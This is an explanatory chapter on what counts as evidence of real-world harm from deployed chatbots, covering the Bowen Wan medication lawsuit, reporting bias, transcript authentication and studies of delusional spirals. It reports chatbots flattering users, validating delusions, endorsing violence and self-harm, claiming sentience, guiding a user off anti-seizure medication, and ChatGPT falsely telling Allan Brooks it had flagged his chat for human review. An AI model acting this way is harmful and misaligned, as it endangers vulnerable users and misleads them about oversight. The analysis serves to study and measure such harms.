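# What counts as evidence about real-world AI harms after deployment

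## What must be shown before a report counts as evidence of harm?

Researchers, regulators and courts use evidence about real-world AI harms to judge whether deployed AI models hurt people, how often, and how. Deployed models are those that the public or organisations use, as opposed to models under test. Most of the documented cases involve chatbots and mental health. Others involve wrong medical advice, court filings with invented citations, deliberate misuse, and damage by AI agents, which are programs that take actions on a user's behalf.

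Unlike medicine and aviation, AI has few established systems for reporting accidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists the ones that exist. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. California requires reports from a handful of leading developers, as will New York from 2027, but only for catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so most of what the public knows about AI harms comes from sources that were rarely designed to measure them.

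### One death and four links

On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy who had died that February, sued OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure drug. The case counts as evidence that ChatGPT harmed her only if it can be shown that she used ChatGPT, that it produced the schedule, that the harm occurred, and that the harm would not have occurred without the schedule.

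Her use of ChatGPT is the easiest part of this case to establish. Reporters from The New York Times obtained her complete chat log from February 2023 to her death, more than 270,000 messages, according to ifeng's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese summary of their article. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a reprint of the same article, reports that she averaged over 1,500 messages a week in 2025. A few screenshots would have been far weaker evidence, because whoever takes a screenshot chooses where it starts and stops.

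The log also contains ChatGPT's output, including a plan to take Wan's daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero within weeks. Earlier, when Wan asked about cutting up pills of another drug without telling her doctor, ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that" (quoted in translation from the Chinese in Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). During the taper, Wan described a gap in her awareness that resembled some of her past seizures, and ChatGPT likened it to a "low-power mode" before sleep. The Times counted at least 158 occasions on which she voiced worry about reducing the medicine. Some replies pointed her to a professional, but many replies about dangerous symptoms did not.

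The evidence for the harm itself is a medical examiner's finding that the cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026) reports this finding, citing the family's law firm. Caixin's *病案录｜华裔癫痫患者之死* (2026) adds that the level of the drug in the blood was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, below the therapeutic range of 3 to 14.

"Would not have occurred otherwise" is much harder to show because it raises two questions. One is whether Wan would have lived if she had stayed on the drug. Her doctor told the Times that, given her history, he would never have considered taking her off it, and the level in her blood is consistent with her having almost stopped taking it. But the examiner also listed an existing brain lesion as a contributing condition, and some people with epilepsy die this way while taking their medicine.

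The other question is whether Wan would have stayed on the drug without ChatGPT. She raised the idea of a lower dose herself. Amazon had laid her off, she had until mid-February to find work to remain in the United States, and she feared that the drug slowed her speech in interviews. But near the end she asked whether she should go back on the medicine, and she might well have done so if ChatGPT had not urged her to stay off it. No court has ruled on any of this.

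Verification means checking that a record is authentic and complete, and that the events it describes took place. Two common problems make this difficult here. First, repeated accounts can look like independent confirmation. The English, Chinese and Swedish accounts appear to trace back to one chat log, one legal complaint and one autopsy, so they count as one case. Second, the product has changed since Wan used it. OpenAI's spokesman said that her version is no longer available and that newer models handle such situations better. The company withdrew that model, GPT-4o, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, a day after the presumed date of death, so outsiders can no longer put her questions to the same product.

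Many published cases do not show that anyone was harmed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents. When a report did not show whether anyone had actually suffered, the researchers imagined the worst case and coded that. In one incident, a chatbot had convinced a user to have a dog put down. The researchers could not tell whether the decision was wrong, but recorded it as though it were. This method is a defensible way to map what might go wrong, but it makes the resulting tally a poor count of actual harms.

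### Where the reports come from

The evidence comes from six kinds of source. Users or their families release transcripts of chatbot conversations. Journalists investigate individual cases, and editors of incident databases compile press stories. Clinicians write up cases of patients whose illness involved a chatbot, or search medical records for such cases. AI companies keep records of how people use their products and publish some totals from them. Plaintiffs make allegations in lawsuits and can then compel a company to hand over internal documents. Academic researchers and polling firms survey people about their experiences.

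People draw very different conclusions from this material, and the conclusions do not all need the same support.

- That a kind of harm can happen. One verified case will do. Wan's log, if authentic, is enough to show that ChatGPT could generate a plan for stopping an anti-seizure drug and keep endorsing it while the user described warning signs.
- How often it happens. This takes a count of cases and also a denominator, the number of people, conversations or messages among which somebody counted them.
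- Whether it is becoming more common. The count and the denominator must both exist for two periods, and the method of counting must stay the same between them.
- Whether one product is worse than another. Each product needs its own rate, and the two groups of users have to be alike in how vulnerable they are and how readily they report.
- Whether the AI caused it. This requires some comparison with what would have happened without the system, a problem for the later chapter on causation.

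A single death can be overwhelming evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) write that press cases and untested lawsuit claims neither represent the population of users nor establish cause. The reviewers add that repeated reports of this kind have motivated clinicians and regulators to pay attention.

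### Why counting reports misleads

The trouble with reading frequencies off a pile of reports comes down to a short identity:

reports = users × harm rate × chance of being reported

The harm rate is the share of users who come to harm in a given period. Someone counting news stories or complaints sees only the number of reports and can't observe this rate directly.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
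| Users | 800 million | 20 million |
| Harm rate | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| People harmed | 800 | 200 |
| Reports, if 5% of harms surface | 40 | 10 |
| Reports, if 10% of harms surface | 80 | 20 |

B is ten times riskier than A for the individual user. But if each harm has a 5% chance of being reported, A produces four times as many reports, and a newspaper reader would reasonably take it for the more dangerous product. The raw count still matters to anyone planning health services, because A has harmed more people in total, but it doesn't measure the risk to each user, which is what most readers want to know.

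Suppose a prominent article about chatbot harm prompts more people to come forward, so that 10% of harms are reported instead of 5%. Reports double for both products, even though the number of people harmed has not changed. If the article names only product A, A's reports double and B's stay at ten.

Dividing reports by the number of users helps, but it recovers the true difference in risk only when harms on both products are equally likely to be reported. In the 5% row they are, so A's 0.05 reports per million users and B's 0.5 reflect the true tenfold gap. But suppose B's users are mostly teenagers who hide their chats from their parents, and only 0.5% of harms on B are reported. B then yields a single report, or 0.05 per million users, which is the same rate as A even though B's users still face ten times the risk.

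This is selection bias, which arises when the cases that become visible differ systematically from those that do not. It distorts the kinds of harm on record as well as their number. Wan's death became public because her parents looked through her phone, the log was intact, and a lawyer and a newspaper took an interest. A user who deletes the chats and has no close family leaves nothing to find. Cases also go unreported when someone followed bad dosing advice but was not hurt, or when a chatbot persuaded someone to see a doctor in time. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built from news stories over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. Li and colleagues note that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over months rarely enters them.

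Even specialists commonly make the mistake of reading a trend from the count. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that AI harm incidents have "surged" with wider use, and takes this to suggest that current approaches to prevention may be falling short. By the identity above, growth in use alone would raise the count, even if prevention were improving.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out in how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They first searched the OECD's AI incident monitor, which is based on news reports. Matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

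Conversations of this kind tripled from roughly 4 million to 12 million, according to estimates based on user numbers and figures published by OpenAI. Those with a bad response grew by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The database alone showed a nearly tenfold rise.

The estimate is fragile. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the team applied that share to every US chatbot user in both years. It also applied OpenAI's assessments of its own models' replies to other companies' products. After allowing for rough errors in the inputs, the team's model assigned 59% of its weight to exposure having risen while harm per conversation fell, and about 10% to both having risen. The rest was unclassified. The estimate also counts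 bad replies, which correspond to the output link in the Wan case, and does not show how many of those users came to harm. Still, it shows why better reporting of exposure is a condition of accurate monitoring in another proposal, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

### Signals and rates

Drug regulators have long worked with this kind of evidence. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, collects reports of suspected side effects in a database known for years as FAERS, which it is now merging into a broader system. Health professionals and patients report voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. CU Anschutz's data guide, *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, explains that nobody has to prove the drug caused the event, that many events never reach the FDA, and that some reach it twice, once from the patient and once from the manufacturer.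 Researchers therefore cannot use the reports to calculate incidence, the rate at which new cases occur. U.S. Pharmacist adds that publicity around a drug affects how often people report an event, which is the effect behind the doubling in the table above.

Regulators keep the reports anyway because they treat them as signals, meaning patterns that justify investigation but don't establish frequency or cause. AAFP's *The Importance of Physicians Identifying and Reporting Adverse Drug Events* explains that in drug safety, a signal is a concern that a product has more adverse events than expected. When FDA staff find a signal, they evaluate it by other means.

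That definition depends heavily on the word "expect". Suppose that 1 adult in 100,000 dies suddenly of some condition each year. Among 800 million adult users of a chatbot, about 8,000 would die of it each year even if every answer they received were perfect. Some of them would be heavy users, and a determined search would find them, so a large number of such deaths would prove little. Wan's case is harder to dismiss as coincidence because the log contains a dosing plan and the blood level matches it.

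Chatbot reports are in one respect a more limited source of evidence than drug reports. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* notes that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but had no comparable requirement for chatbots as of 2026. Several websites accept accounts of chatbot harm, but most people have never heard of them. Users also send feedback to the companies, which treat it as commercially sensitive.

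### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

A tester knows the denominator exactly, but one limit of testing is sample size. Reiter describes a rare trial with real patients, in which 100 people used a Google chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment while physicians watched. The physicians stopped no sessions and stepped in during three to give safety information or minor corrections. That is encouraging, but a harm that affects one patient in a thousand would not appear in a trial of 100 people about nine times out of ten. Medicines have the same problem. The FDA notes that rare safety concerns are more likely to emerge after approval, when many more patients take the drug.

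Most health tests of chatbots recruit people to play patients. Reiter doubts that they behave like real patients, who care far more about the answer and arrive with beliefs about their illness. The people at greatest risk are the least likely to be in the sample. Diel and colleagues found that existing reviews of chatbots in mental health mostly cover structured use, often with clinical oversight, whereas much of the observed harm comes from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

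The length of a conversation can also affect the replies. According to ifeng, the chatbot's early replies to Wan about cutting lamotrigine suggested consulting a doctor, but over several hours it began praising her for managing her own dose instead. A tester who sent only her opening question might have marked the answer safe. Many chatbots also have a memory feature that carries details from earlier conversations into new ones, so someone who has used a chatbot for three years and a tester with a new account can type the same words and receive different replies.

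People also find uses that no test plan anticipated. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of US adults had turned to AI chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice the share a year earlier. Most of them had used a general-purpose product. Wan began in 2023 with questions about relationships, health insurance and disability benefits.

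## What can chat transcripts released by users prove?

A transcript, or chat log, is the stored text of a conversation between a user and a chatbot. It can show what the chatbot wrote and what the user typed to get that reply, which few people can recall accurately months later. But "transcript" can mean anything from one cropped image to a file of several hundred thousand messages, and these differ greatly in what they can prove.

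### Screenshots, share links, exports and donated logs

Screenshots are the weakest form of transcript evidence. Anyone with a desktop browser can edit the text on a web page before taking a screenshot, and the result will look like a real reply. Cropping is a problem even when every visible word is genuine, because earlier messages influence later replies. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when 350 more messages of chat history preceded the exchange. A cropped image can therefore hide that the user spent hours steering the chatbot towards a reply, or that the chatbot had been writing such things for weeks.

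A share link opens a copy of a conversation on OpenAI's own site, so the user can't rewrite the chatbot's words but can still choose what to include. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows the conversation as it was when the user created or last updated the link, and the user can share just a single response. Someone could ask for a villain's speech in a story and then share only the speech. The link also stops working if the user deletes it, the conversation or the account, so anyone relying on it needs a dated copy.

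Viewers of a share link also can't see the user's custom instructions, which apply to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters for users on the free and cheapest plans and 5,000 for most others. That is enough to tell ChatGPT to speak as a conscious being in love with its user, and a conversation shared from that account would look spontaneous.

A full account export reveals much more, including the custom instructions and every conversation the user has not deleted, usually with the time and model version for each message. It also includes abandoned replies. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree that gains a branch each time the user regenerates an answer or edits an earlier message, and the screen shows only one path through it. A reader of the export can therefore tell whether the chatbot endorsed an idea in its first reply or only after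 the user had regenerated the answer many times.

Users sometimes donate their logs to researchers, who remove names and other identifying details. A donated log may be a full export or just a few conversations pasted into a Word file.

| | Screenshot | Share link | Full account export | Donated research log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Always possible | User can share one reply or stop early | Only deleted chats are missing | Depends on what the user gave |
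| Edited text | Easy | Very hard | Possible, as the files are plain text | Possible, unless researchers watched the export |
| Regenerated answers | Hidden | Usually hidden | Included | Included if the donor gave an export |
| Custom instructions | Hidden | Hidden | Included | Included if the donor gave an export |
| Memory from other chats | Hidden | Hidden | Partly visible through the earlier chats | Partly visible if the donor gave the earlier chats |
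| Model version | Often missing | Often missing | Usually recorded | Usually missing from PDF and Word files |

### How to authenticate a transcript

An investigator, who might be a journalist, a researcher or an expert witness, can check most of this in a fixed order.

1. Watch the user make a new export instead of accepting a file. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains that an export requested in ChatGPT's settings can take up to seven days to arrive, that the download link expires after 24 hours, and that the user must be signed in to the same account to use it. The investigator should be there for the download as well as the request.
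2. Compute a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Store the original and work on a copy.
3. Find every published excerpt in the new export and read what surrounds it. For a share link, the export lists the link's ID next to the ID of the conversation it came from.
4. Check that the file is consistent with itself. Times should run in order, each reply should attach to an earlier message, and model names should fit the dates. A reply labelled GPT-5 from before that model's release in August 2025 would suggest tampering. Faking one reply is easy, but faking a year of consistent messages is not.
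5. Look for gaps. An export can't restore deleted chats, but later messages may refer to them, and the user may have forwarded parts of them to friends. The user may also have a second account.
6. Read the custom instructions, the abandoned branches and the earlier chats for anything that could have shaped the reply.
7. Compare the log with evidence from outside the chat, such as medical records, receipts and messages to other people. In Bowen Wan's case, the level of the drug in her blood fitted the schedule in her log.

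The procedure is harder when the user has died. Relatives need access to the person's account, or at least to the email address or phone number linked to it. The company has a copy of whatever it has not erased, but outsiders usually have to go to court to get it.

Sending the same messages to the chatbot again is a poor test of a transcript's authenticity, because good behavior the second time doesn't show that the transcript is fake. Chatbots give different replies to the same prompt, and companies retire old models. Testers also tend to use the API, the connection meant for software developers, while users type into the app. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the two directly in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) because testers almost never use the app.

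Even an authentic log doesn't prove who was typing, and it doesn't always show whether the user meant what they wrote. Some of the conversations described below seem to have begun as fiction or role-play and turned into real belief, with no clear point where the change happened.

### Nineteen people's logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 19 people who reported that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Others came through media contacts, and Allan Brooks, a user whose transcript had made the news, helped the researchers find participants. Some participants had already appeared in widely read articles, so the study and those articles cover some of the same cases.

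The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One participant supplied 31% of all the messages, and three supplied more than half. The paper's main percentages are averages of the participants' individual rates, so the heaviest users don't dominate them. Wan's log is over two-thirds the size of the whole collection.

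The logs vary in completeness. Ten participants gave the researchers ChatGPT's export in its original data format, and one gave a web-page version. The other eight gave PDF or Word files, from which the researchers could not identify the model. Most of the conversations whose model they could identify were with GPT-4o. Five participants supplied only one conversation each. If a participant chose that conversation because it had gone badly wrong, it has some of the same weaknesses as a screenshot.

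For the full exports, the researchers followed one path through each branching conversation, usually the one the user last had open. They left out hidden messages, although these can influence the replies. The study therefore describes roughly what users had on their screens and can't show how often users regenerated an answer until they liked it.

### How reliable are the labels?

The team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. The almost 400,000 messages were too many to read closely, so the team had a language model label them. It gave each message a score from 0 to 10 for each code, and scores at or above a cutoff counted as a match.

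To test this classifier, the team drew 20 messages for each code, of which ten were messages that the classifier had flagged and ten were random. Three people labelled each message. The classifier agreed with the majority of them on 77.9% of the 560 messages. That sounds better than it is, because two labellers who guess will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

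The human majority labelled 34% of the messages "yes", and the classifier labelled 53% "yes". Random guessing at those rates would produce agreement about 49% of the time, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57 (the paper reports .566). Agreement among the human labellers, measured with a related version of kappa, was .613. The classifier therefore agreed with the humans only slightly less than they agreed with one another. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the codes themselves, so a better model wouldn't remove it.

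Agreement varied widely between codes around the overall figure. The human majority agreed with 13 of the classifier's 14 flags for chatbot messages that claimed sentience, but with only 4 of 13 for messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 3 of 10 for messages that encouraged violence. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that some of the study's findings deserve much more trust than others. Among the randomly drawn messages, the classifier flagged 49 and the human majority only 25, so many of the raw rates are probably too high.

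Two researchers also read every message that the classifier had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 of 133 about violence, and used only those in the analysis. The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was therefore 85% for suicide or self-harm and 62% for violence. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, can't be calculated from these counts. Measuring it would require reading a large sample of the unflagged messages to look for people who wrote about suicide in euphemisms.

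### What the logs contain

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were classified as sycophantic. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy, but the study's category also includes repeating the user's point back to them and ordinary encouragement such as "You're on the right track". Encouragement alone appeared in about 65% of messages. Attributing grand significance, which is closer to what most people mean by sycophancy, was flagged in 37.5%, but this is one of the codes for which human labellers often rejected the classifier's flags.

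The evidence on claims of sentience is stronger. In 21.2% of their messages, and in all but one of the logs, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings. Every participant wrote as though the chatbot were sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

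The paper gives two figures, 15 and 19, for how many participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. The 15 comes from a table that counts only people with at least five flagged messages, while the 19 may include people with just one. Fifteen is the safer number because a single flag can easily be a mistake, and the researchers' later summary also uses it.

The chatbots' replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. After users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged their pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this looks like a misplaced discouragement figure, and the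 later summary gives 33.3%. The categories overlap because the researchers counted a behaviour if it appeared anywhere in the next three messages.

The 33.3% still needs caution, because the researchers confirmed the users' violent messages by hand but relied on the classifier for the chatbot's replies, and it was often wrong on this code. Most of the violent messages also came from very few people, as only two participants wrote five or more. A single reply that anyone can read is better evidence here than the percentage. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and wrote that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should "do it with her beside you." This reply shows that a chatbot can endorse killing people, whatever the classifier's error rate.

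In the study, conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This shows little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, because the researchers compared messages at the same relative position. Halfway through a long conversation, for example, more remains than halfway through a short one. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who talk to a chatbot for days may become romantic.

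### Does the chatbot influence the user?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same 19 people's logs to ask whether the chatbots fed the users' delusions or merely echoed them. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will too, and this effect fades with every turn. The researchers separately estimated the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and the effect of each one's messages on its own later messages.

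Removing the chatbot's effect on the user made the model fit the logs significantly worse. The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing half its strength in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. Over whole conversations, the biggest effect was the chatbot's on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

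This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it uses the order of events, but it doesn't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. A user who is becoming ill may bring up stranger and stranger subjects, and the chatbot's replies will then predict the user's next messages without influencing them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no experiment, since deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical. The classifier also read the three messages before the one it was labelling, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have affected how it labelled the user's next message. The labels describe what a message says and are not diagnoses.

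### The missing comparison group

All 19 participants reported harm, so their logs can show what happens in such cases but not how these cases differ from ordinary heavy use. Suppose chatbots are sycophantic in 70% of their messages to people who develop delusions. If the figure is also 70% for people who chat just as much and stay well, the amount of sycophancy does not distinguish the two groups. If it is 35%, sycophancy may be a warning sign. The study's data fit both possibilities equally well. Its researchers do not propose using their codes to tell delusional logs from others, and they note that several of the behaviours also occur in ordinary chats.

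A useful comparison group would be people who used the same models in the same months, sent similar numbers of messages and reported no harm. Some of them should have talked at length about physics, religion or AI consciousness, because otherwise a difference in subject could be mistaken for a difference in risk. Researchers would recruit both groups in a similar way and run the same classifier on their logs, without telling the human checkers which group a message came from. The comparison would also show how often the classifier finds "delusions" in the conversations of people who have none. It would not settle what caused the harm, because chatbots adapt to their users and people who are already unwell may draw out worse replies.

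The donors may also differ from other people who are harmed. They had kept their logs, recognised that something had gone wrong, and were willing to let strangers read very private conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) offers a rough comparison. It analysed 185 written accounts, about half from users and half from relatives, partners and others close to a user. The researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts, but found that the chatbot had validated them in only 50 of those. In the donated logs, the classifier flagged every participant's chatbot at least five times for endorsing delusions.

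The donors may have been extreme cases, or people writing a short account may leave out much of what the chatbot said. But belief in AI consciousness was common in both the accounts and the logs. It appeared in 47 of the 102 accounts with delusions and was a main theme in about half of the logs.

Logs also show little about what happened to the person. The 19 logs came with almost no medical information, and only four participants gave their age and gender. Interviews can fill some of these gaps. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode about how their thoughts, feelings and behaviour had changed. Two of the researchers also worked on the log study, so the interviews are not entirely independent support for it.

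### Larger and more public collections

Large collections of ordinary conversations might supply the missing comparison. The best known is WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues released in 2024. They collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats recorded. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a collection of similar size from a site where people try out and compare models.

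These collections have a denominator, so anyone can calculate the share of conversations that contain a given behaviour. But the conversations are mostly short, averaging two or three exchanges in WildChat, and people who know that strangers will read their chats may avoid private subjects. The collections also don't record what happened to users afterwards. If one in 10,000 WildChat users had developed delusions, the data would include about 20 of them, with no way to tell which users they were. *DelusionEval* notes that general chat-log collections miss the long emotional exchanges that matter here. They can serve as a baseline for brief, everyday use, which differs from how the 19 participants used chatbots.

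*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has nearly the opposite design. The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and news sites, kept 68 harmful conversations and wrote a corrected version of each. To qualify, an incident had to involve a text chatbot, and the exact conversation or a large part of it had to be public. The researchers accepted screenshots that were consistent with the system and the reported failure, as well as exchanges confirmed by reliable news organisations or the developer. These checks are less strict than those described above, but readers can see for themselves what the chatbot wrote.

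Like other collections built from news stories, RealHarm is skewed towards short, dramatic events over harm that builds up slowly, and a single exchange is enough for inclusion. In one example, a user asked Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and it replied that "it was made up".

RealHarm counts harm to the company that runs the chatbot, not harm to the user. Le Jeune and colleagues found that reputational damage was the main harm in almost 90% of incidents, and they acknowledge that relying on public reports probably influenced this result. A failure that stayed private would rarely have damaged a company's reputation, and it could not have entered the collection.

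## What do journalists and incident databases add?

A chat log records only the conversation, so it rarely shows whether the user acted on a reply, was already ill, or told anyone else what was happening. Much of what the public knows about these things comes from reporters, and the editors of incident databases turn news stories into entries that researchers can count.

### What a reporter can find outside the chat

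Bowen Wan's log contains a schedule for stopping her medicine, but that doesn't prove she took fewer tablets. Her father told The New York Times that she had admitted cutting down when they spoke by phone in early February, and that she had been slicing her tablets with a pill cutter. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, reproduces this passage from the article. The father's account fits the level of the drug in her blood, but the blood test is stronger evidence because he is suing OpenAI.

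Relatives can only describe what they noticed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) covers the death of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Her mother knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first thought job hunting was the cause. A reporter would need both the chat log and the family's account to show that she had suicidal thoughts and how well she hid them.

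Official records help establish dates, events and earlier illness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) retells Rolling Stone's account of Alex Taylor, who was 35 and had bipolar and schizoaffective disorder. In April 2025, Taylor told ChatGPT he planned to "spill blood" and provoke the police into shooting him. Officers shot him dead the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. The chat log can show what he intended, but police records and witnesses are needed to establish what he did, and medical records to establish what illness he already had. Employment records can be just as useful when someone blames a chatbot for the loss of their job, because they show whether the person lost it before or after heavy use began.

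Reporters can also question people inside the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe puzzling emails that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began to receive in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. A longer extract in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) adds that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. OpenAI therefore could not have counted such cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they had to review.

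### Allan Brooks and The New York Times

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, spent three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a new kind of mathematics. He came to believe he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption behind global payments, and wrote to the US National Security Agency and other bodies to warn them. The New York Times published his story that August. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints it with the reporters' note on their methods.

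The reporters found Brooks through a comment he had posted on Reddit. They asked for and received a full export of his ChatGPT history, and analysed the conversations from 6 May onward, when he asked the chatbot to explain pi. From then on Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. The reporters read hundreds of the transcript's 3,000-odd pages, used AI systems to search it by theme and summarise each day, and wrote code to check their statistics. In their note, they don't mention testing whether the export was authentic, for example by watching Brooks download it. But more than 5,000 consistent exchanges would be very hard to forge, and OpenAI, which received parts of the transcript, did not dispute them in its published replies.

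Because the reporters had the whole log, they could count how often Brooks asked for a reality check. He asked more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real. The article's figure of 300 hours of conversation over 21 days is less reliable. It comes to more than 14 hours a day, and the article doesn't explain how the reporters measured it. A log records when messages were sent, which is a poor guide to how long someone spent reading them.

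Other evidence came from Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who examined the formulas and the programs meant to prove them and was not persuaded. Brooks's best friend, Louis, described how he and other friends had been drawn in too. Louis's account counts against any explanation based entirely on Brooks's state of mind.

Two clinicians disagreed about that state of mind. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features." She also thought it significant that Brooks was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without psychological trouble. His therapist told the reporters he did not think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional. But Vasan judged from the text alone, and the therapist first saw Brooks in July, weeks after the belief had collapsed. A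 medical record from May might have helped, but the article mentions none. The article states as fact that Brooks had no history of mental illness, whereas Michigan Public (2026) attributes this to Brooks himself.

The reporters also gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the log and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they joined it. This shows that other models could continue the delusion once ChatGPT had built it up, but not that they would have started it. Gemini had helped to end the delusion in May, when Brooks described the whole scenario in a new conversation and Gemini put the chance that the scenario was true at close to 0%.

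The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses, so it matters that somebody else was able to examine the same log.

### What Steven Adler found in the same log

Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, including on safety, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission after a Times reporter introduced them. He is not neutral either, since he publicly warned about the pace of AI development when he left the company. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) focuses on what happened after Brooks realised that the discovery was false.

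Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. Anyone reading only the transcript could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had received a warning and ignored it. According to Nolan, the messages were so insistent that Adler himself wondered whether the company had added such a feature since he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT could neither trigger a human review nor see whether a conversation had been flagged automatically. The transcript alone could not have shown that ChatGPT's claims were untrue.

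The chat log does not include Brooks's emails to OpenAI's support staff. According to Adler, the replies told Brooks how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, then offered general advice about errors, and after several more emails he still had no sign that anyone had read his reports. The Times article also describes formulaic replies, but says Brooks eventually received one that seemed to come from a person and acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards". The two accounts therefore give different impressions of how the company responded.

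Adler then ran the log through classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. Landymore gives no figures for ordinary conversations, so readers can't tell how unusual these percentages are. Similar flags were also often wrong in the study of 19 donated logs.

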